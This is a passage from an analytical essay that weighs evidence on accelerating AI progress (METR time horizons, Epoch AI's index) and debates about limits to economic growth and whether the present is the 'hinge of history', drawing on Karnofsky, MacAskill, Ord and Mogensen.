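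Alexander is right that copying software avoids the delay that made von Foerster's forecast impossible. But training a new model still takes months and building a chip factory takes years, so the loop's length wouldn't necessarily go to zero. On Ord's analysis, the likelier result is a higher growth rate, perhaps a much higher one, but not infinite growth.

### Whether AI has sped up

If AI were already helping to speed up its own development, its growth rate should be rising. This would appear as an upward bend on a log scale, but it would be hard to see on an ordinary chart, where even steady exponential growth gets steeper.

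METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the full series since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onward. It grows 3.6 times in a year at the first pace and 17 times at the second. On a log scale, the trend from 2024 is more than twice as steep as the trend for the full series, whereas a pure exponential would have a constant slope.

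Epoch AI finds a similar acceleration in its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

Both organisations had already seen the data when they compared these periods. METR's table also gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, so each later start date makes progress look faster. Accelerating growth would produce this pattern, but so can chance, because a short period contains few models and one or two strong ones at the end can make the trend line steeper. Someone who tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest change will often find a bend in a steady but noisy trend.

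Data from after the choice are a better test. Epoch AI's index rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, close to the earlier estimate of 15. The faster pace has therefore lasted, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but it hasn't increased further. For time horizons, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since reported doubling times of about four months. That is between the earlier figures of 89 and 196 days, although the institute's figure is for a stricter horizon at which systems must succeed 80 per cent of the time. METR also corrected its method in March 2026 and cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Applying the full cut to the newest models would lengthen the 89-day doubling time only to about 93 days.

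So far this looks more like Hanson's picture, in which one exponential gives way to a faster one, than like a hyperbola. The simplest hyperbola is already ruled out. Under $kA^2$, time horizons with a doubling time of 89 days would become infinite in 128 days. Counting from the end of January 2026, when METR published the table, that was early June, and AI systems still fail at long tasks. With a power of 1.1 instead of 2, the date would be mid-2029, and with 1.01 it would be around 2061. Two years of data are too few to distinguish these curves from each other, or from an exponential, which never reaches infinity.

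Ord shows that even a steadily rising growth rate doesn't imply that a quantity will become infinite at a finite date. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, it would roughly follow $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but it stays finite at every date. On a log scale it is a parabola, as is the solution that Kurzweil printed by mistake in 2001.

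METR's series also has a ceiling, because its tasks take people at most about 16 hours and METR considers estimates above that unreliable. By the spring of 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had reached at least 16 hours. METR can't tell from these tasks whether the trend later bent upward or downward or continued.

Longer tasks would raise a different problem. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's measure of reliability, the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. It fails once in every 10 tasks at first, once in 20 after five years, once in 50 after eight and once in 100 after nine. In year 10 it stops failing, and the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite. These figures are the same as those for the hyperbola in the first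 table. The measure does reach a singularity, but only because the system gets 100 per cent on one kind of task. Ord concludes that even an infinite time horizon wouldn't prove that a system was as intelligent as a person, because the tasks don't test everything people can do, such as learning continually from experience.

Epoch AI's index has no such limit in principle, but it has the problem of units that Walsh raised. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. Rescaling an index's points might therefore remove a gradual steepening, but not a sudden bend. If progress nearly doubled in speed within a few months in 2024, it would have done so on any smooth rescaling, because over so short a period, rescaling multiplies every gain by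 almost the same factor. The scores are too few and too noisy to show whether the index steepened gradually or bent suddenly.

The cause of the speed-up affects whether it will continue. Foresight Institute argues that most things grow exponentially when left to themselves, and that faster growth usually has an outside cause. In markets, faster growth is typically a bubble, in which rising prices attract buyers who raise prices further. Its article describes a statistical test that identified the bubbles that ended in October 1987 and in 2000. The writer also expected investors to invest heavily in AI once it became useful enough, which would make AI grow faster than exponentially for a time.

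Something like that has happened in AI, where the surge in spending on chips has paid for larger training runs, which raise the scores without AI having improved itself. Growth from this source depends on how much more money investors can add. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looks for signs that AI is improving itself and judges OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat.

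Spending and self-improvement could produce the same bend, so the slope alone can't distinguish them. Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited range can show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. He suggests measuring the loop directly by requiring the leading AI companies to report how long each stage of training takes. If those times stop falling, growth can't be heading for a mathematical singularity, but it could still be dangerously fast. A steady tenfold speed-up in research would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

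## Whether limits to growth make the present era unusual

Even growth of a few per cent a year will exceed any physical limit if it continues long enough. If fast growth has to end, it fills only a limited part of history, and people alive now are living in that part. This claim is about the present's place in the whole of history, so it doesn't depend on a knee in the curve or a threshold.

### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

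Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), made this argument about the world economy. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was building on an earlier version by Robin Hanson. The argument runs as follows:

1. The economy grows by 2 per cent a year. The world as a whole has grown faster, but Karnofsky uses a rate closer to that of the richest countries, which can't grow by catching up with anyone.
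2. At 2 per cent, the economy doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it is about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size.
3. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms.
4. Nothing travels faster than light, so people can't use matter from outside the galaxy within 8,200 years.
5. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's whole world economy. Karnofsky thinks growth will almost certainly slow down or stop before then.

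The multiplication is right:

$$1.02^{8200} = 10^{8200 \times \log_{10} 1.02} \approx 10^{70.5} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{70}$$

Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high estimate of its mass, 4.5 trillion suns, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. The result is 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, or about six world economies per atom. This count is too high, because hydrogen is the lightest atom and most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms. Sandberg and Manheim's *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) uses a mass of 1.5 trillion suns, only 6.5 per cent of it ordinary matter. Those figures imply 46 times fewer atoms than Karnofsky's, but this brings the limit forward by only about 190 years.

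Growing from today's economy to one world economy per atom takes 232 doublings, however fast they come. A higher growth rate only uses them up sooner:

| Growth | Doubling time | Time to reach one world economy per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 16,100 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,100 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 4,700 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 232 years |
| 100% a month | 1 month | 19 years |

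Karnofsky also cites a calculation that growth in energy use would reach a limit sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

### A position between a floor and a ceiling

Kelly's argument that every point on an exponential looks the same depends on the curve extending forever in both directions. If growth has a floor and a ceiling, the number of doublings is finite, and points on the curve differ in how many doublings remain.

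A rough floor for the economy is one person living on a dollar a day. Sandberg and Manheim put the world's yearly output at about $100 trillion, which is 38 doublings above that floor. With 232 doublings left before the ceiling, the present is about 14 per cent of the way up, counted in doublings. This figure depends on the choice of floor and ceiling, but not on how the chart is drawn.

The present era is unusual because the economy is growing so quickly, not because it is 14 per cent of the way up. On Hanson's estimates, the economy took about a thousand years to double under farming. At today's pace it doubles every 35 years, which can continue for only about another 8,100 years. If civilisation lasts for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, growth at this pace will fill less than a hundred-thousandth of that time. On a log chart of the whole billion years, the line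 would be almost flat, then jump, then flatten again. People living during the jump could recognise it from their own growth rate, regardless of where their chart ended.

Karnofsky concludes that the twentieth and twenty-first centuries are the two fastest-growing so far, and that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest ever. The exception would be a future with repeated collapses, in which the same doublings happen more than once.

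Within the jump, however, Kelly's argument still applies. If growth stays at 2 per cent, an economist in the year 5000 will see the same line as an economist today. The argument from limits to growth therefore makes an era of about eighty centuries unusual, without favouring any year in it.

Some readers asked why they should care about a limit thousands of years away. Karnofsky replied in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and that from that perspective the current level of growth has only just begun. That is a good reason to call the era unusual, but it is less useful for predicting the next twenty years.

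### How the fast growth could end

Karnofsky describes three ways the present growth rate could end. Growth might slow gradually until the economy stopped expanding, a catastrophe might destroy much of the economy or kill everyone, or growth might speed up and reach the limits much sooner. He doesn't think gradual slowing is the most likely, because growth has accelerated over the long run. If people could copy human minds, or build AI that did the same work, he thinks the economy might double every year or even every month. The economy could then grow far faster this century than in any other.

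The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's estimates of the pace of change. Bess starts from the claim that people would match the progress of the twentieth century in fourteen years and then again in seven, and keeps halving the time. After fifteen steps, or about 27 years, a century's worth of progress would take eight hours.

But this halving turns Kurzweil's exponential into a curve that reaches a singularity after a finite time, 28 years. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil estimated, the successive periods from 2000 last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they don't shrink to eight hours until the 2140s. A century of progress in eight hours would be just as hard to believe then, so Bess is right that the trend has to stop, but his calculation doesn't show that it must stop before 2045.

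Bess compares exponential trends to a nuclear chain reaction, which ends when it uses up its fuel or when the explosion blows the fuel apart. An economy could likewise run out of improvements to make, or a new invention could wreck it.

### Whether value needs atoms

The weakest step in Karnofsky's argument is the claim that limited matter limits value. A good song uses no more atoms than a bad one, and a better medicine may use fewer. Several readers asked why people couldn't keep making life better without using more material.

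In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that they might, then asks how good life would have to become. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy could be a person who had a whole year of such seconds. With 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this changes the date by little more than a century.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about twenty billion times better.

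Karnofsky argues, without claiming proof, that people would have to transform life beyond recognition to approach the limits to growth. He thinks that once they understood how to do so, they would probably get close to those limits quickly, and would have no reason to keep improving by exactly 2 per cent a year. He also asks why anyone should expect a trend that is a couple of hundred years old to last another ten thousand.

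He assumes that 2 per cent growth means 2 per cent more of whatever people value, but growth statistics may not measure that over such long periods. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, points out that people today can buy many things their ancestors couldn't, but can no longer buy some things that have disappeared, such as dodo meat. He also notes that the American economy grew by about 50 per cent in twenty years without using more energy. The 2,500-year limit on energy use is therefore a poor guide to when the economy must stop growing.

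Sandberg and Manheim look for an upper bound by making increasingly generous assumptions. They imagine the galaxy's entire mass converted into people, about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them, and ignore the need for food or air. If each person produced as much in a year as the whole world does now, the average return over 100,000 years on everything people could invest today would be only 0.1 per cent a year. If each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would be 0.3 per cent.

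They also give a reason why growth must eventually fall below any exponential. People spreading out at nearly the speed of light would reach a volume of space that grows as the cube of time. If the matter they can use, $Q$, is proportional to $t^3$, its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

The annual growth rate from expansion falls to 2 per cent after 150 years and to 0.03 per cent after 10,000. Any further growth has to come from getting more value out of each atom. Sandberg and Manheim think the value per atom is limited too, because whatever does the valuing is a physical object that can hold only a finite amount of information.

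Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ceiling. If people could get a trillion times more value from each atom than he allows, 2 per cent growth could last only about 1,400 years longer. He would be wrong only if value per atom could keep growing exponentially without limit.

### Whether growth is already slowing

Growth may slow long before it reaches a physical limit. To check his 2 per cent figure, Karnofsky calculated average American growth up to July 2020. It was 2.5 per cent a year from 2000, 2.2 per cent from 2010 and 2.05 per cent from 2015. These periods overlap and all end during the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of a trend. But MacAskill cites economists who have found slower growth in the richest countries. He also cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which falling birth rates could slow growth or even make it negative by the end of this century.

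A lasting slowdown would make the present era stand out more, since fast growth would have lasted two or three centuries instead of eighty centuries. It would also make the explosion less likely, at least until some new technology brought growth back.

Karnofsky's evidence that science has accelerated is less reliable than his growth figures. He cites Isaac Asimov's history of science and discovery, which starts four million years ago but devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. Karnofsky concedes that such books may favour the recent past, as lists of milestones do.

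### An unusual time and an influential one

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, concluded in his chapter on Parfit that this claim is probably false. He accepts that the present is unusual but asks how influential it is, meaning how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly now instead of investing them for later.

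He defines influence this way because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should give now or save. At 5 per cent interest, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. Saving is therefore attractive unless the present offers opportunities that later generations won't have.

The definition also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has a chance to shape the whole future of humanity but no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer would live at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because nobody could use the chance deliberately.

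MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument for Parfit's claim. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to come across an invention that decides the future, such as a dangerous weapon or a very capable AI. He suggests that someone who sees even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth should give at least that chance to the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is only 0.1 per cent per century. Rapid change also makes long-term plans less reliable, which could reduce people's influence.

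He adds that influence seems to have been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing about most threats to humanity and held moral views that most people now reject. If knowledge keeps improving, people in later centuries should be able to do more good with the same resources.

### How unlikely it is to live at the hinge

MacAskill's other argument is that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

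Only very strong evidence can overcome long odds. Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about three for a well-run medical trial with a just-significant result. The arguments that the present is a hinge of history are informal and mostly about technology that doesn't exist yet.

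He also calls the claim "fishy". If people conclude that they live at the most important time ever, the most likely explanation is that they have reasoned badly, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order was most likely never shuffled. People have made this mistake before. Over two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

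Li Si is a real example of what Kelly imagined with Benjamin Franklin. An earlier version of MacAskill's argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), tried to allow for such false alarms. He supposed that in one of the past hundred centuries, people had seemingly good evidence that they were living at the most influential time, but were not. On that assumption, such evidence could improve the odds by a factor of at most 100. He thought one century in a hundred was a low estimate, given the rise of the major religions, the Reformation and the world wars. Overall, he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but called the range very unstable.

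In a comment on the 2019 post, Toby Ord objected to treating all times as equally likely. Some decisive events, such as human extinction, can happen only once and prevent later ones, so the chance should be higher for earlier times. Ord used a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event hasn't happened in $n$ periods and nothing else is known about how likely it is, the chance that it happens in the next period is

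$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so this one has a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by his measure the coming century makes up about a twentieth of human history, and its chance is about 5 per cent. A variant of the rule gives about 2.5 per cent.

MacAskill replied that the result depends heavily on where the count begins. Starting with the first mammals gives a very different answer from starting with the Industrial Revolution. He also showed that the chances needn't add up to one. If only three people ever live, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives a total chance of only three-quarters. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that make later ones impossible.

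Ord admitted that his own argument has a problem, because Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. One reply suggested that such a long wait should make people expect a very low chance of such an event in each century, and Ord agreed that this could weaken part of his case. In a note added to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill called his original argument from prior odds "very poorly stated" and referred readers to the chapter.

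The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) that the version in MacAskill's chapter still misstates Parfit's view. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live later, so if it were true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

Allowing for extinction changes the odds enormously. Let $N$ be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. The chance of being among the most influential million is the average of $1/N$ over all possible futures, which is different from 1 divided by the average $N$. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, then

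$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] \geq 0.1 \times \frac{1}{7{,}700} = \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure, but nearly all of the increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. A reader commenting on the 2019 post made the same point about Ord's rule, saying that the chance of having great influence over a long future remains tiny.

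Mogensen also doubts MacAskill's claim that influence has been rising, because it requires the present to be more influential than any earlier time, which is also unlikely by MacAskill's own standard. The distinction between spending and investing is unclear, because persuading more people to care about the distant future counts as investing, while shaping a society's values seems to count as spending.

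Karnofsky says in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that even if humanity took 100,000 years to spread across the galaxy, people alive now would be among the earliest intelligent life in it. On this view, anyone who expects such a future already has to accept that the present is an extremely unlikely time to be alive. But a reader of the 2019 post argued that being so early is itself suspicious, and might mean that the future will be short or that early people don't have much influence after all.

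### What the evidence would have to show

Historical evidence could help settle how much people should trust their sense that they live at an important time. If historians found that people in ten of the past hundred centuries had equally good reasons to think they were at the hinge of history, such reasons could raise the odds only tenfold. If historians found no such centuries, MacAskill's objection would be much weaker.

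Fast growth could last for eighty centuries, so it isn't enough to show that this century is the hinge. Those who think it is need evidence that something irreversible will happen soon and that people can affect it now. Extinction would qualify, as would an AI that permanently fixed one set of values. Karnofsky's explosion would make either more likely to come soon, and a sustained rise in the growth rate of the whole economy would be a sign that the explosion had begun. MacAskill, in turn, needs a reason to think that people will still have comparable opportunities in a few centuries.

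None of this supports 2045 in particular. The economy would have to double every month from now on to reach Karnofsky's ceiling by the end of that year. Kurzweil's singularity doesn't require the economy to get anywhere near the ceiling, so the ceiling can't help to date it. If the decisive year were equally likely to be any of the next 8,100, 2045 would have a 1 in 8,100 chance. Ord's rule makes earlier centuries more likely than later ones, but it doesn't distinguish 2045 from 2035 or 2065. MacAskill's low prior counts against each of those years equally, and only specific evidence about AI or some other technology would make one of them more likely than the rest.
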